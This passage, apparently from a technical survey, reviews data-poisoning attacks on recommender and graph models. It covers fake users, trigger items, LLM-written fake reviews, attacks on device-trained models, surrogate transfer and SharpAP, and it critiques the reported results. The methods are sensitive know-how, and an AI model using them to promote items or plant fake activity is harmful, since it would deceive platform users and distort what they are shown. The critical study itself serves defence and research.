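Li, Wang and colleagues, whose gradient method an earlier section derived, wrote down three goals for fake users. Let $\bar M_{ij}$ be the clean model's predicted rating of item $j$ by real user $i$, let $\hat M_{ij}$ be the poisoned model's, and let $\Omega$ be the set of ratings in the data. The goals are

$$R^{\text{av}}=\sum_{(i,j)\notin\Omega}\left(\hat M_{ij}-\bar M_{ij}\right)^2,\qquad R^{\text{in}}=\sum_i\sum_{j\in J_0}w_j\hat M_{ij},\qquad R^{\text{hybrid}}=\mu_1R^{\text{av}}+\mu_2R^{\text{in}}$$

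$R^{\text{av}}$ is the untargeted goal, and $R^{\text{in}}$ is the targeted goal for a chosen set of items $J_0$. The weight $w_j$ is positive to promote an item and negative to demote it. The combination described earlier, which promotes an item while limiting other changes, is the hybrid goal with a negative $\mu_1$. The paper calls this leaving a "light trace".

$R^{\text{av}}$ is meant to represent the system's error, but it compares the poisoned predictions with the clean ones, not with the ratings people actually gave. A change that made the predictions more accurate would therefore count as damage.

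The light-trace goal also limits how far it is worth raising the promoted item's predicted ratings, because the sum of changes it penalizes includes those for that item. With the settings in the experiments ($\mu_1=-1$, $\mu_2=1$, $w_j=2$), raising one user's predicted rating for the item by $x$ adds $2x$ to the total and subtracts $x^2$, so the total is highest when the rating rises by exactly one point.

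Li, Wang and colleagues used MovieLens, a dataset of 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 people, and rescaled the ratings to run from −2 to 2. The attacker knew the algorithm and its settings. They tested attacks with four goals: disrupting all predictions, disrupting them while demoting one film, promoting one film, and promoting it while leaving little trace. They chose the film at random from those with an average predicted rating of about 0.8.

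The paper tests two optimised attacks, one of which also tries to make the fake users resemble real ones. Both disrupted predictions and promoted films more effectively than fake users with random films and ratings. The attack without the resemblance condition disrupted the predictions most, and also trying to demote a film weakened the disruption only slightly. A smaller test with 1,000 users and a different factorisation method gave similar results. The paper plots these results without giving the values, so it's hard to tell how large the differences are.

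Later work on fake users has concentrated on promotion, perhaps because fake ratings have more effect when they target one item. The average film in MovieLens has about 740 ratings, and the average user has rated about 145 films. If an attacker added 1% more users (1,380), each rating 145 films, and spread their ratings evenly, each film would gain about seven ratings. If all the fake users rated the same average film, it would have almost three times as many ratings as before. Promotion can also succeed with little effect on the accuracy of recommendations, as it did in Tang, Wen and Wang's test on artificial data, where an attack put an item in the top ten of over half the users.

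### Promoting one item through another

IndirectAD, an attack by Mao and colleagues, relies on co-occurrence. An item that doesn't suit a group of users is hard to promote to them directly, so the attack looks for a "trigger item" that is easier to promote. It runs one round of optimisation on each candidate with a surrogate model and picks the one that responds most. The fake profiles then contain both the trigger and the target item, and the attack optimises the rest of each profile to promote the two together. In the earlier example, the thriller would be the trigger and the cookbook the target.

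The main results come from a dataset of Amazon book reviews, with matrix factorisation as the victim model and a group of users with similar tastes as the target audience. With 0.1% fake users, the target item appeared in the top 20 recommendations for 1.14% of the group. With 0.05% fake users, it did so for 0.38%. It appeared in nobody's top 20 in the clean model or under Tang, Wen and Wang's attack, which promotes the target directly.

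The 1.14% reached with 10 fake users is probably only 12 real users, and the 0.38% reached with 5 is probably only 4. Mao and colleagues don't state how many users they tested, but every hit ratio in their main results for this dataset is a multiple of 1/1,050, which suggests 1,050. If the two attacks were equally good and the hits were independent, all 12 hits would go to the same attack about once in 2,000 trials, and all 4 would do so once in eight. The result with 10 fake users is therefore convincing, but the one with 5 could be luck.

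The number of hits in a single run may be even lower, because the 1,050 could be a total over several runs. Some of the hit ratios for randomly chosen users must be averages over several runs, since they are as small as 0.0039%, or one in about 25,600, and the whole dataset has only 21,965 users.

The baseline, Tang, Wen and Wang's attack, doesn't always have a hit ratio of zero either. In one table, its hit ratio for randomly chosen users is 0% with 5 or 10 fake users. In a later table for the same dataset, model and kind of users, it is 0.31% with 10 fake users and 0.15% with 5. IndirectAD reached 0.74% and 0.19% in that later experiment. Its lead is still clear with 10 fake users, but with 5 it is smaller than the spread between runs.

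On MovieLens, the effect of fake users is hard to separate from noise. Without them, the neural recommender Mult-VAE put the target item in the top 20 recommendations for 6.41% of users in one experiment and 7.04% in another. With three fake users, the figure was 6.72%, between the two clean results.

Even where IndirectAD works, the target item stays far down most users' lists. In one set of runs on the book data, the target reached the top 20 for 0.36% of users, but its average rank was about 20,340 out of 20,679. The attack seems to raise the item's rank sharply for a few users and have little effect on the rest.

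Using a trigger still seems sound. When Mao and colleagues replaced their search with a simpler rule, which picks the item that the group ranks highest relative to other users, the hit ratio with 10 fake users was 0.53%, about half that of the full attack. Direct promotion achieved nothing in the same comparison.

### Triggers in models that read a history in order

Generative recommenders, a newer kind of model, treat a user's history as a sentence and generate the next item's code piece by piece, as a language model generates words. In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested how much a trigger matters in such a model. They added fake histories equal to 1% of the data, each made up of random items followed by the target. In a second version, they placed a popular trigger item just before the target. The table shows how many percentage points each version added to the target's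 hit ratio in the top ten.

| Dataset | Random items, then target | Random items, trigger, then target |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 0.1 | 43.3 |
| Office products | 0.0 | 33.5 |
| Short videos | 1.3 | 9.8 |

Both versions contain the target equally often, so its frequency can't explain the difference. But the test covers only users whose history ends with the trigger. If one customer in 500 bought the trigger last, a gain of 43.3 points would affect less than 0.1% of all customers. Recommendations for other histories stayed about as accurate as before on the two product datasets and became slightly worse on the video data.

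Zhang and colleagues' full attack also selects the items before the trigger, which helped only in some settings. Selecting them raised the gain from 19.9 points to 36.7 with 0.5% fake histories on the industrial data. With 1% on the office data, the full attack scored 33.9, compared with 33.5 for random items. Some of these figures may be noisy, because doubling the number of fake histories on the office data lowered the gain from 11.5 points to 5.0 when the items before the trigger were popular ones.

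### Fake reviews

Some recommenders also read the text of reviews, which gives a fake user a second way to influence them. Yang and colleagues' attack, RAGAN, uses a language model to write a review for each fake rating. They tested it on DeepCoNN, a model that predicts preferences from reviews. On the musical instruments data, the promoted product was in no real user's top ten before the attack. With 0.5% fake users, or about seven accounts, it reached the top ten of 33.2% of real users, and with 3% it reached the top ten of 56.2%. An earlier attack with less polished reviews achieved 12.2% and 39.9% at the same levels.

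The experiment doesn't show how much of this effect comes from the text, because Yang and colleagues did not test the same fake ratings without reviews on DeepCoNN. The closest comparison is a version of RAGAN that wrote its reviews without using real ones as examples. With 3% fake users, its hit ratio was 40.6%, compared with 56.2% for the full RAGAN, so the quality of the writing probably matters.

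The results for models that don't use reviews are harder to explain. The weaker writing also lowered the hit ratio on matrix factorisation, which uses only ratings, from 63.1% to 55.8%. RAGAN trains its ratings and reviews together, so better reviews may have improved the ratings it generated. The difference could also be ordinary variation between runs, which the paper doesn't report. Either way, RAGAN's reviews can't directly account for its large lead over the older attacks in the first table of this section, since neither model in that table uses reviews.

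### Models trained on users' devices

A federated recommender keeps each user's history on their own device. The device trains the model locally, keeps the user's embedding private, and sends the server only its proposed changes to the item embeddings and other shared parameters. The server combines the changes from many devices. An attacker who controls a device can send any change to an item's embedding without inventing a history to produce it.

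This makes promotion much easier. Yan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Spattack*, tested eight attacks on a MovieLens dataset with 6,040 users, using about six malicious devices (0.1%). Two earlier attacks put the promoted films in the top five recommendations of every user who hadn't already watched them. The paper's own attack, Spattack, aims to reach only users who have watched all of a small set of films. It put the promoted films in the top five for all of these users and 3.8% of the others. The model's ordinary accuracy stayed the same.

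The target group is small, however. The paper's percentages are consistent with fewer than 100 target users in this dataset. If so, the 3.8% represents about 230 people, and more users outside the group than inside it saw the promoted films. In data from the games platform Steam, the target group appears from the percentages to have 61 users, and the promoted games reached the top ten of 57.7% of everyone else, or more than 2,000 people. Spattack is more selective than the attacks that reach everybody, but most of the people it reaches are outside the target group.

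### Evidence from real platforms

Sellers use fake activity on real platforms. Digital Commerce 360, a trade publication, reported that the logistics arm of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba had ended a partnership with a shipping firm that helped merchants create fake orders. *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the "Ride Item's Coattails" attack, which closely resembles IndirectAD. The attack uses fake clicks to create a false association between a popular product and a low-quality one, so that the recommender promotes the low-quality product alongside the popular one.

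Fake orders and clicks don't prove that a model changed its recommendations. Fake orders also raise a product's sales count, which shoppers can see, so the product might sell better even if the recommender ignored the orders. To measure the effect on the model, the platform would have to train it with and without the suspicious activity and compare the results, which an outsider can't do. Yang and colleagues write that Amazon, eBay and Sony have reported such attacks, but an attack doesn't necessarily change a company's recommendations much.

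Academic experiments on live services come closer to showing an effect. Mao and colleagues mention one that made real users' browsers send fake clicks to YouTube, Google and Amazon, which changed real people's histories. An attacker with only fake accounts can't do that. Another experiment planted false co-visits, in which the same visitor appears to view two items, on YouTube, Amazon, eBay and Yelp. A "people who viewed this also viewed" list can depend on little more than a count of such visits. Attacking such a list shows that fake activity can affect live recommendations, but it doesn't show that a few fake users can change how an item is recommended by influencing the embeddings of a large trained model.

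### What benchmarks show about large systems

Attack papers usually give the budget as a share of users, and Mao and colleagues use this share to argue that their attack needs few resources. On a platform with a million users, 1% is 10,000 fake accounts and 0.05% is 500. The table gives rough estimates of how many people each fake account reaches in the studies above, after subtracting the clean model's hits where the paper reports them.

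| Study and setting | Fake accounts | Real users reached | Per fake account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues, books, top 20 | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Tang, Wen and Wang, least popular places, top 50 | 131 | 230 | 1.8 |
| Tang, Wen and Wang, most popular places, top 50 | 131 | 510 | 3.9 |
| Yang and colleagues, instruments, LightGCN, top 10 | 43 | 370 | 8.5 |
| Yan and colleagues, films, trained on devices, top 5 | 6 | 300 | 50 |

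The rows differ in list length and in how many items the attacker promotes, and the first row counts only the tested group. Still, outside the device-trained case, a fake account reached between one and nine people in these settings. Appearing in a list doesn't guarantee a click or a sale, so an attacker might gain very little from each account.

These ratios may not hold on a large platform. In the cookbook example, the effect depends on the number of fake readers relative to the book's real readers, not the total number of users. An average book in Mao and colleagues' data has about eight readers, so ten fake ones more than double its audience. An obscure product on a huge site may have just as few buyers. Attacking it would then take no more accounts than on a small site, and they would make up far less than 0.05% of users.

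Competition among items has the opposite effect. The book dataset has 20,679 items, while Alibaba's marketplace Taobao offered a billion at the time of the report on fake orders. A shift that lifts a book past 20,000 others may not lift a product past a billion. A researcher could test which effect is stronger by keeping the number of fake users fixed and running the same attack on larger and larger samples of one dataset.

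Benchmarks also stop after one round of training, whereas a real platform keeps collecting data. Once the promoted item appears in people's lists, the next version of the model learns from how they respond. If they ignore the item, their behaviour will gradually undo the attack. If they click on it, they add genuine links to the attacker's fake ones, and the item may stay in the lists even after the platform removes every fake account.

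## Transfer to models the attacker cannot inspect

Platforms rarely publish their recommendation models, so an attacker usually has to design the attack using a different one. In the usual procedure, as Tang, Wen and Wang describe it, the attacker collects the data that the victim model will learn from, such as public reviews or follows, and trains a surrogate model on it together with some fake profiles. The attacker then adjusts the profiles to promote the target item in the surrogate's recommendations, retrains the surrogate and repeats. Finally, the attacker adds the profiles to the real data, and the platform trains its own model. The attacker can measure success on the surrogate in every round but cannot control the effect on the victim model.

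According to Tang, Wen and Wang, experiments with optimised fake users before 2020 used the same model as surrogate and victim, so they did not test whether the attack transferred to a different model. In several of the results below, the attack affects another model more than it affects the surrogate, so a same-model test does not give an upper bound on the attack's effect on other models.

### Why poison can transfer, and why it fails

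Poisoning can transfer from one model to another because it changes the data, and different models learn much the same things from the same data. Mao and colleagues give this explanation for their attack, IndirectAD. They built its fake profiles using a matrix factorisation model, and the profiles also promoted items in two autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress rows or columns of the user-item table and then reconstruct them. All three models learn which items occur together in users' histories.

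The thriller and the cookbook from the last section show how an attack can transfer between models. Four fake users who list both books raised thriller readers' scores for the cookbook from 0 to 0.25 in a simple embedding model. A neighbourhood recommender compares the two books' lists of readers instead of embeddings, for example by dividing the number of shared readers by the number who read either book. The same four fake users raise this similarity from 0 to 4/1,008. The two scores are on different scales, but both rise because the fake users list both books.

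Transfer fails when the changes depend on something specific to the surrogate. In an earlier example, a fake user with a factor of 2 gave an item a rating of 5, which raised the model's prediction for real users from 0.8 to 1.56. The surrogate computes that factor from the fake user's other ratings, and a different model may compute another value from the same profile. If the victim model computes a factor of 0.2, the prediction rises only to 0.99. An attacker who optimises against a single surrogate can't tell whether the chosen filler items produce a large factor in most models or only in that one.

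Graph models also differ in the length of the paths they take into account. As discussed earlier, linking a neighbour of node $i$ to a neighbour of node $j$ raises DeepWalk's score for the pair but leaves their number of common neighbours at 0.

*Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) separates the part of an attack that transfers from the part that doesn't. It perturbs the embeddings of models meant to work on many different graphs, rather than poisoning their training data. It compares a perturbation that can use the whole embedding space with one that has the same budget but is restricted to the part that the graphs share. The unrestricted perturbation worked better on Cora, where the attacker computed both, but about half of its budget lay outside the shared part and fitted Cora's classes. On PubMed, a graph from a different field, it succeeded 6.5%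 of the time, no better than a random perturbation, while the restricted one succeeded 22.4% of the time.

### A measure of transfer

The simplest measure divides the gain on the victim by the gain on the surrogate. If $m$ is the quantity that the attacker wants to raise, such as the share of users who are shown the target item, then

$$T=\frac{m_{\text{victim}}^{\text{poisoned}}-m_{\text{victim}}^{\text{clean}}}{m_{\text{surrogate}}^{\text{poisoned}}-m_{\text{surrogate}}^{\text{clean}}}$$

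In the rating example, the gains are 0.19 and 0.76, so $T$ is 0.25. For an untargeted attack, the same formula works with the loss of accuracy in place of the gain.

$T$ does not measure the size of the effect. An attack that reaches one extra user on each model has a $T$ of 1, as does one that reaches a thousand extra users on each. If a better optimiser doubles the gain on the surrogate but raises the gain on the victim by only 50%, $T$ falls even though the attack has become more harmful. When the gain on the surrogate is close to zero, a little noise in that gain can change $T$ greatly.

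A low $T$ may occur because the poison fits only the surrogate or because the victim is hard to poison by any method. To tell these apart, a study can design a second attack directly against the victim and report the transferred gain as a share of the direct attack's gain. Few studies do this for every victim, since it requires a working attack on each model.

### Transfer between graph embedding methods

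Sun and colleagues tested the poisoned graphs from their untargeted attack on five methods: DeepWalk, LINE, node2vec, the graph autoencoder VGAE, and spectral clustering, which takes its embeddings from the eigenvectors of a matrix. They added or deleted 100, 200 or 300 links in Cora and Citeseer and measured average precision. The attack transferred best when it was built on DeepWalk, and VGAE was the most resistant to it. Adding links did more harm than deleting them, as it had when the attack was tested on the same method it was built on.

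These results appear as heat maps without numbers, so $T$ cannot be computed, which matters when comparing surrogates. With 200 added links on Cora, the attack built on DeepWalk lowered DeepWalk's own average precision by 0.358, while the attack built on LINE lowered LINE's by only 0.083. The DeepWalk attack could therefore lose three quarters of its effect in transfer and still do about as much damage as the LINE attack does on LINE. The optimiser may simply work best on DeepWalk. DeepWalk's longer walks could also help, because they lead the attacker to change structure that several methods use.

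The autoencoder's resistance is equally hard to interpret. If it used the papers' word lists as features, as Kipf and Welling's model can, it had information that the attacker couldn't change. Its resistance to poison built on other models is also weak evidence that it would resist an attack designed for it. Li, Zhuang and colleagues, whose surrogate was also a VGAE, made a VGAE predict a chosen false link in at least 90% of attempts, although their attack was targeted.

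Bojchevski and Günnemann report results for node classification rather than link prediction. They deleted the same links before training each of six models. The attack chooses links using the matrix that DeepWalk approximately factorises, so the surrogate is the version of DeepWalk that factorises this matrix exactly. The table shows the percentage change in each model's F1 score, a classification measure that combines precision and recall.

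| Model | Cora, 250 links | Cora, 500 links | Citeseer, 250 links | Citeseer, 500 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk, exact factorisation | −3.6 | −5.2 | −7.6 | −9.7 |
| DeepWalk, usual training | −4.0 | −4.7 | −5.7 | −11.5 |
| node2vec | −2.0 | −3.5 | −6.5 | −10.2 |
| Spectral embedding | −2.1 | −4.6 | −3.6 | −4.6 |
| Label propagation | −5.8 | −9.0 | −5.0 | −6.3 |
| Graph convolutional network | −3.3 | −2.3 | −2.2 | −8.6 |

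Label propagation has no embeddings and spreads known labels along the links, yet on Cora its performance fell more than that of the model the attack was designed for, with a $T$ of 1.6 to 1.7. The deleted links evidently carried information that any method would need. For the graph convolutional network, $T$ ranged from 0.29 to 0.93, and deleting 500 links from Cora harmed it less than deleting 250.

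That erratic result is probably noise. A baseline that deleted central links lowered the same network's score by 6.3% with 250 deletions, more than the attack's 3.3%, but by only 0.6% with 500. The attack did more harm than this baseline to the other five models in every setting, so the general finding that the deletions transfer is much more reliable than any single ratio.

*IGA-LWP* (2026) extends the idea to predicting link weights, such as the number of messages between two students. It reports that graphs altered to mislead one such predictor also mislead DeepWalk, node2vec and a graph convolutional network, and attributes this to structural information that the models share.

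### What affects transfer between recommenders

Tang, Wen and Wang varied the surrogate and the victim on the Gowalla data, using 131 fake users. They chose the victims to differ from the surrogates. NCF uses a neural network to combine user and item embeddings. Mult-VAE is an autoencoder. CML scores a pair by the distance between two embeddings instead of their dot product. ItemCF is a neighbourhood method without embeddings.

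Fake user profiles generated using matrix factorisation with an unrolled training run transferred well to every victim model. CML, which scores items by distance, was about as vulnerable as the models that use dot products, so the scoring function mattered little. Tang, Wen and Wang conclude that the fake users pull the target items towards real users in the embedding space, which both reduces the distance and raises the dot product.

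Attacks seemed to transfer better when the victim model's architecture was similar to that of the model they were built on. One attack built on ItemAE, an autoencoder, was especially effective against Mult-VAE, which is also an autoencoder. ItemCF, the least similar victim, resisted most attacks, but not the unrolled one.

The popularity of the target items affected transfer as much as the choice of victim model did. The table gives $T$ for the unrolled matrix factorisation attack, computed from the published top-50 hit ratios.

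| Popularity of target places | Gain on surrogate, points | ItemAE | NCF | Mult-VAE | CML | ItemCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 3.9 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 1.85 | 1.12 | 2.70 |
| Next 20% | 2.5 | 0.35 | 1.18 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 2.40 |
| Next 25% | 2.2 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Bottom half | 1.8 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

For the most popular places, the attack affected three of the five victims more than the surrogate. ItemCF gained 10.6 percentage points, from 15.0% to 25.5% of users, although it has no embeddings for the attack to move. Its $T$ falls below 1 only for places outside the most popular quarter. NCF shows nearly the opposite pattern, with its lowest $T$ for the most popular places. The published table doesn't report the spread between runs, so some of this variation may come from which places were chosen as targets.

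The table also shows that $T$ is a poor measure of harm. $T$ is 0.88 for NCF on the least popular places and 0.58 for ItemAE on the most popular ones, but the gain is 1.6 points in the first case and 2.3 in the second.

Tang, Wen and Wang suggest replacing the single surrogate with a group of different models, an approach that had worked in other fields, but they didn't try it.

### SharpAP and the nearby worst case

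Xie and colleagues keep one surrogate but plan for a victim that differs from it. Their method, SharpAP, can be added to existing gradient attacks. It starts from an attack loss, which is low when the target items outrank the others:

$$L_{\text{atk}}=-\sum_{t}\sum_{u}\log\frac{e^{\hat s_{ut}}}{\sum_j e^{\hat s_{uj}}}$$

Here $\hat s_{ut}$ is the predicted score of target item $t$ for real user $u$, and $j$ runs over all items. Ideally, the attacker would consider every model that fits the poisoned data well, find the one with the highest attack loss, and improve the fake profiles against that model. If even the worst case has a low loss, so does every other model. But nobody can search all possible recommenders, so SharpAP searches only among small changes to the surrogate's parameters. This adds a third level to the two-level problem from earlier:

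$$\min_{F}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\ L_{\text{atk}}(\theta^*+\delta)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}L(\theta;R,F)$$

$R$ is the real data and $F$ is the set of fake profiles. The innermost problem trains the surrogate and gives its parameters $\theta^*$. The middle problem finds the change $\delta$ to these parameters, of length at most $\epsilon$, that weakens the attack most. The outer problem chooses fake profiles that still work after that change.

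The middle problem has a cheap approximate answer, which is to move the full distance in the direction where the attack loss rises fastest:

$$\hat\delta=\epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L_{\text{atk}}(\theta^*)}{\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{atk}}(\theta^*)\|_2}$$

In each round, the attacker trains the surrogate on the real and fake data, shifts its parameters by $\hat\delta$, and computes the gradient for the fake profiles at the shifted parameters. The attacker then updates the profiles and keeps only the highest-scoring items in each profile, up to the number an average real user has. The shift needs only one extra gradient calculation per round, and on MovieLens it increased the running time of one attack from 465 to 483 seconds.

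Suppose two sets of fake profiles, P and Q, give attack losses of 1.0 and 1.2 on the surrogate. An ordinary attack would choose P because its loss is lower. But if the gradient has length 10 for P and 2 for Q, a shift of 0.05 in the worst direction raises the losses to about 1.5 and 1.3, so SharpAP would choose Q. The "sharpness" in its name is how steeply the loss rises around the surrogate.

### The bound

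Xie and colleagues support the method with a bound. Let $\theta^v$ be the victim's parameters, and assume that they lie within distance $\epsilon$ of the surrogate's. Also assume that the attack loss is smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved. Then

$$L_{\text{atk}}(\theta^v)\le L_{\text{atk}}(\theta^*)+\epsilon\,\|\nabla L_{\text{atk}}(\theta^*)\|_2+\tfrac12\beta\epsilon^2$$

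The proof first uses smoothness to show that the loss at $\theta^v$ is at most the loss at $\theta^*$, plus the dot product of the gradient with $\theta^v-\theta^*$, plus $\frac12\beta\epsilon^2$. The dot product is largest when $\theta^v-\theta^*$ points along the gradient, where it equals $\epsilon$ times the gradient's length. An ordinary attack reduces only the loss at $\theta^*$, while SharpAP reduces the sum of that loss and $\epsilon$ times the gradient's length.

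The mathematics is sound, but the result depends on an assumption about the distance between the models' parameters. Xie and colleagues argue that recommenders trained on the same data map it into a common embedding space, so their parameters "may not be arbitrarily distant", though they don't measure this distance.

For matrix factorisation, the assumption can fail even between two copies of the same model. The surrogate's training loss depends only on the dot products of user and item embeddings and on the embeddings' lengths, so applying the same rotation to every embedding leaves the loss unchanged. For example, if a user and an item both have the embedding $(1,0)$ and both are rotated by 90 degrees to $(0,1)$, their dot product is still 1, but the parameters have moved by a distance of 2. That is 40 times the $\epsilon$ of 0.05 used in the experiments. MovieLens-1M, as prepared for those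 experiments, has 6,014 users and 3,232 items. If all 9,246 embeddings had length 1, a random rotation would typically move the parameters by about 136.

Rotation alone doesn't make the bound inapplicable, because the victim's embeddings can be rotated to match the surrogate's as closely as possible without changing the predictions. The bound would then apply if the remaining distance were at most 0.05. This condition is very strict, because a distance of 0.05 spread evenly over 9,246 embeddings allows each to differ by only about 0.0005. Two training runs with different random seeds probably differ by much more.

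Models with different architectures can make different predictions even with identical parameters. Suppose a user has embedding $(1,0)$, an item has $(0,1)$, and the two are linked only to each other. Matrix factorisation gives the pair a score of 0. LightGCN averages each embedding with its neighbour's, so both become $(0.5,0.5)$ and the score is 0.5. The bound uses one function $L_{\text{atk}}$ for both models, but here the same parameters produce different attack losses. If one compared the final embeddings after averaging instead, the distance would depend on how each model scales its scores, which BPR training doesn't fix. The distance also isn't defined if the victim uses 128 numbers per embedding and the surrogate uses 64.

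Xie and colleagues also plot the attack loss around the surrogate and find it smoother with SharpAP. But the plot covers a far larger region than the bound does. By their description, even the grid points closest to the surrogate have random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.7 added to every parameter.

The bound therefore can't explain why SharpAP transfers to LightGCN or BPR, though the method may work for a related reason. Fake profiles that still work after a small change in the surrogate may depend less on details specific to that model. A control that shifts the parameters by the same distance in a random direction would show whether the worst-case direction matters or whether any disturbance during the search helps.

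### What SharpAP achieved

The main experiments use WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation, as the surrogate, with fake users equal to 1% of the real ones. The attacker promotes five items, and a hit means that at least one of them is in a user's top 20. RevAdv is the name that later papers give to Tang, Wen and Wang's attack. SGL and SimGCL are variants of LightGCN with an additional training goal, which is to give each node similar embeddings when the graph or the embeddings are slightly disturbed. These are the shares of users with a hit on MovieLens-1M:

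| Model | Clean | RevAdv | RevAdv with SharpAP | Relative gain, RevAdv | $T$, RevAdv | $T$, with SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (surrogate) | 6.1% | 7.4% | 7.8% | 21% | 1 | 1 |
| BPR | 2.9% | 3.3% | 4.3% | 13% | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| LightGCN | 4.2% | 4.9% | 6.4% | 18% | 0.57 | 1.33 |
| SGL | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 15% | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| SimGCL | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 34% | 0.40 | 0.49 |

Random fake profiles raised the share by less than 0.1 points on every model, so RevAdv's profiles did transfer, though only weakly. SharpAP roughly tripled the gain on BPR and LightGCN. It also increased the gain on the surrogate itself, where the attack did not have to transfer to a different architecture.

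RevAdv transfers badly to SimGCL when measured by absolute gain, but not by relative gain. SimGCL gained 0.5 points (about 31 users) and the surrogate gained 1.3 (about 78 users), but these are relative gains of 34% and 21%. Xie and colleagues use relative gains in their introduction to argue that RevAdv overfits its surrogate. Their chart covers the top ten and compares WRMF with BPR, LightGCN and SGL. It omits SimGCL, the only victim whose top-20 result contradicts the argument.

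SharpAP reportedly raises the hit ratio by 48% on BPR and 27% on WRMF compared with the clean model. Compared with RevAdv, the increases are 30% and 5%.

On Gowalla, the attack doesn't seem to overfit to the surrogate. Without SharpAP, RevAdv gained 0.16 points on WRMF but 0.66 on LightGCN and 0.64 on SGL, so $T$ was about 4 for both. SharpAP again increased the gains on all five models. On a much larger set of Amazon book ratings, SharpAP's benefit was consistent but tiny. With 526 fake users, RevAdv reached about 11 more people on the surrogate, and SharpAP added about 6 to that. On SimGCL, SharpAP raised the gain from about 27 people to 38, but $T$ fell from 2.5 to 2.3 because the gain on the surrogate grew by a larger proportion.

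SharpAP raised the hit ratio in all 75 comparisons in the main tables, which combine five existing attacks, five models and three datasets. This is good evidence the shift helps, even if the bound doesn't explain it. Most of the benefit goes to items that are already popular. When the attacker promoted items from the top 20% on MovieLens, SharpAP added 1.2 to 3.0 points to RevAdv's hit ratios. For items from the bottom 80%, it added 0.04 to 0.12 points, or between two and seven users.

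SharpAP can also target one group of users. One test on the MovieLens data tried to promote popular items to the 1,705 women but not to the 4,309 men. The BPR model trained on clean data already had a top-ten hit ratio 1.1 points higher for women. RevAdv widened the gap to 1.5 points, and SharpAP to 3.6.

Xie and colleagues repeated the MovieLens experiment with LightGCN as the surrogate, so transferred attacks can be compared with direct ones. RevAdv gained 1.15 points on LightGCN when built on LightGCN and 0.74 when built on WRMF, so the transferred attack kept 64% of the direct attack's effect. From LightGCN to WRMF, it kept 69%. With SharpAP, the profiles built on WRMF did better on LightGCN (6.4%) than those built on LightGCN (6.1%). Perhaps WRMF is easier to optimise against, in which case an attacker who knew the victim model might still choose a different surrogate.

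These comparisons deserve some caution. The two tables report results for different surrogates, but their hit ratios and NDCG values for WRMF and BPR are identical when SharpAP is added to RevAdv, which looks like a copying error. The clean hit ratio for SimGCL is 1.5% in one table and 2.4% in the other, a difference larger than RevAdv's gain in either, although the other four clean hit ratios match.

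### Attackers with only part of the data

The attackers in these tests don't know the victim model, but they have all of its training data. Xie and colleagues suggest that an attacker could collect the data through open interfaces or from public profiles. Yan and colleagues object that many attacks need all or a large part of the interaction history, which is often unrealistic because platforms keep such data private or spread it over many devices.

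*Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation* (2025) makes a weaker assumption, that the attacker can access only the public histories. It trains the surrogate on those and optimises the fake histories against it. Because the victim trains on all the histories, the surrogate differs from it in data as well as architecture, and either difference could explain a poor result on the victim.

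Missing data can badly distort the attacker's estimate of success. In the simple model with the thriller and the cookbook, suppose that the cookbook has 400 real readers and the attacker can see a random tenth of all users. The surrogate then has about 40 real cookbook readers, and four fake users raise thriller readers' scores by $0.5\times4/44=0.045$. On the full data the increase is only $0.5\times4/404=0.005$, nine times smaller. The attacker would still correctly see that the thriller is a good item to include, because it is clearly popular in the sample. In this example, the attacker misjudges the number of fake users needed more than what their profiles should contain. But public data is seldom a random sample. People who write reviews may buy different things from those who don't, so the attacker could misjudge the profiles too.

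The cross-model tests above vary only the model. A study could separate the effect of limited data from the effect of a different architecture by first reducing the attacker's share of the data while keeping the surrogate and victim architectures the same, and then changing the architecture as well.

### Attackers who see only scores or lists

An attacker who can query the victim might try to do without a surrogate, but queries are less useful for poisoning than for evasion. In an evasion attack, the trained model responds to each altered input at once, whereas the effect of poison can be seen only after the platform retrains. Tang, Wen and Wang updated their fake profiles 50 times in one experiment, which would take 50 weeks on a platform that retrains weekly. *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack* also considers intensive querying impractical, so it uses a surrogate.

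AlignPoison, the attack on generative recommenders from the last section, avoids the wait by querying only the clean model. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker see the full catalogue, submit any history and read the list of recommended items. The attacker sees no scores, no real users' histories and no popularity statistics. The attack has to choose which items should come before the trigger in the fake histories, and estimates two things from the lists:

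- How common an item is, from how often it appears in the lists returned for other items.
- How naturally the trigger follows a short sequence of items, from the trigger's rank in the list returned for that sequence. The attack discards sequences for which the trigger isn't in the list.

It multiplies the two estimates, each raised to an adjustable power, to get a score $U$ for every remaining sequence. It then divides the fake histories among the sequences in proportion to $e^{U/\alpha}$. With scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and $\alpha=0.2$, the shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. A smaller $\alpha$ gives the highest-scoring sequence a larger share.

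Zhang and colleagues retrain the victim on the poisoned data, so their experiment does test poisoning with very limited access. They report a lead of up to 16.3 percentage points over the strongest competing attacks, though choosing the earlier items helped only in some settings, as the last section described. The two estimates are also imperfect. For example, a recommender that shows popular items too often would make those items look more common than they are. The attack also needs at least one query for every item in the catalogue, through an interface that accepts invented histories. Many services don't offer one, because they build recommendations only from an account's own recorded activity.

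An attacker who can see numerical scores has more information, and the score-guided corruption of knowledge graph triples described in an earlier section assumes this access. *Graph Poisoning for Node Rank Manipulation*, by Hosseini, Hamidi Rad and colleagues, uses scores to lower a node's rank in search results. The program deletes each of the node's links in turn, records how the node's score changes, and trains a small model to predict these changes from the surrounding graph. The program then averages the model's predictions over several samples of the neighbourhood and deletes the links with the largest predicted effect.

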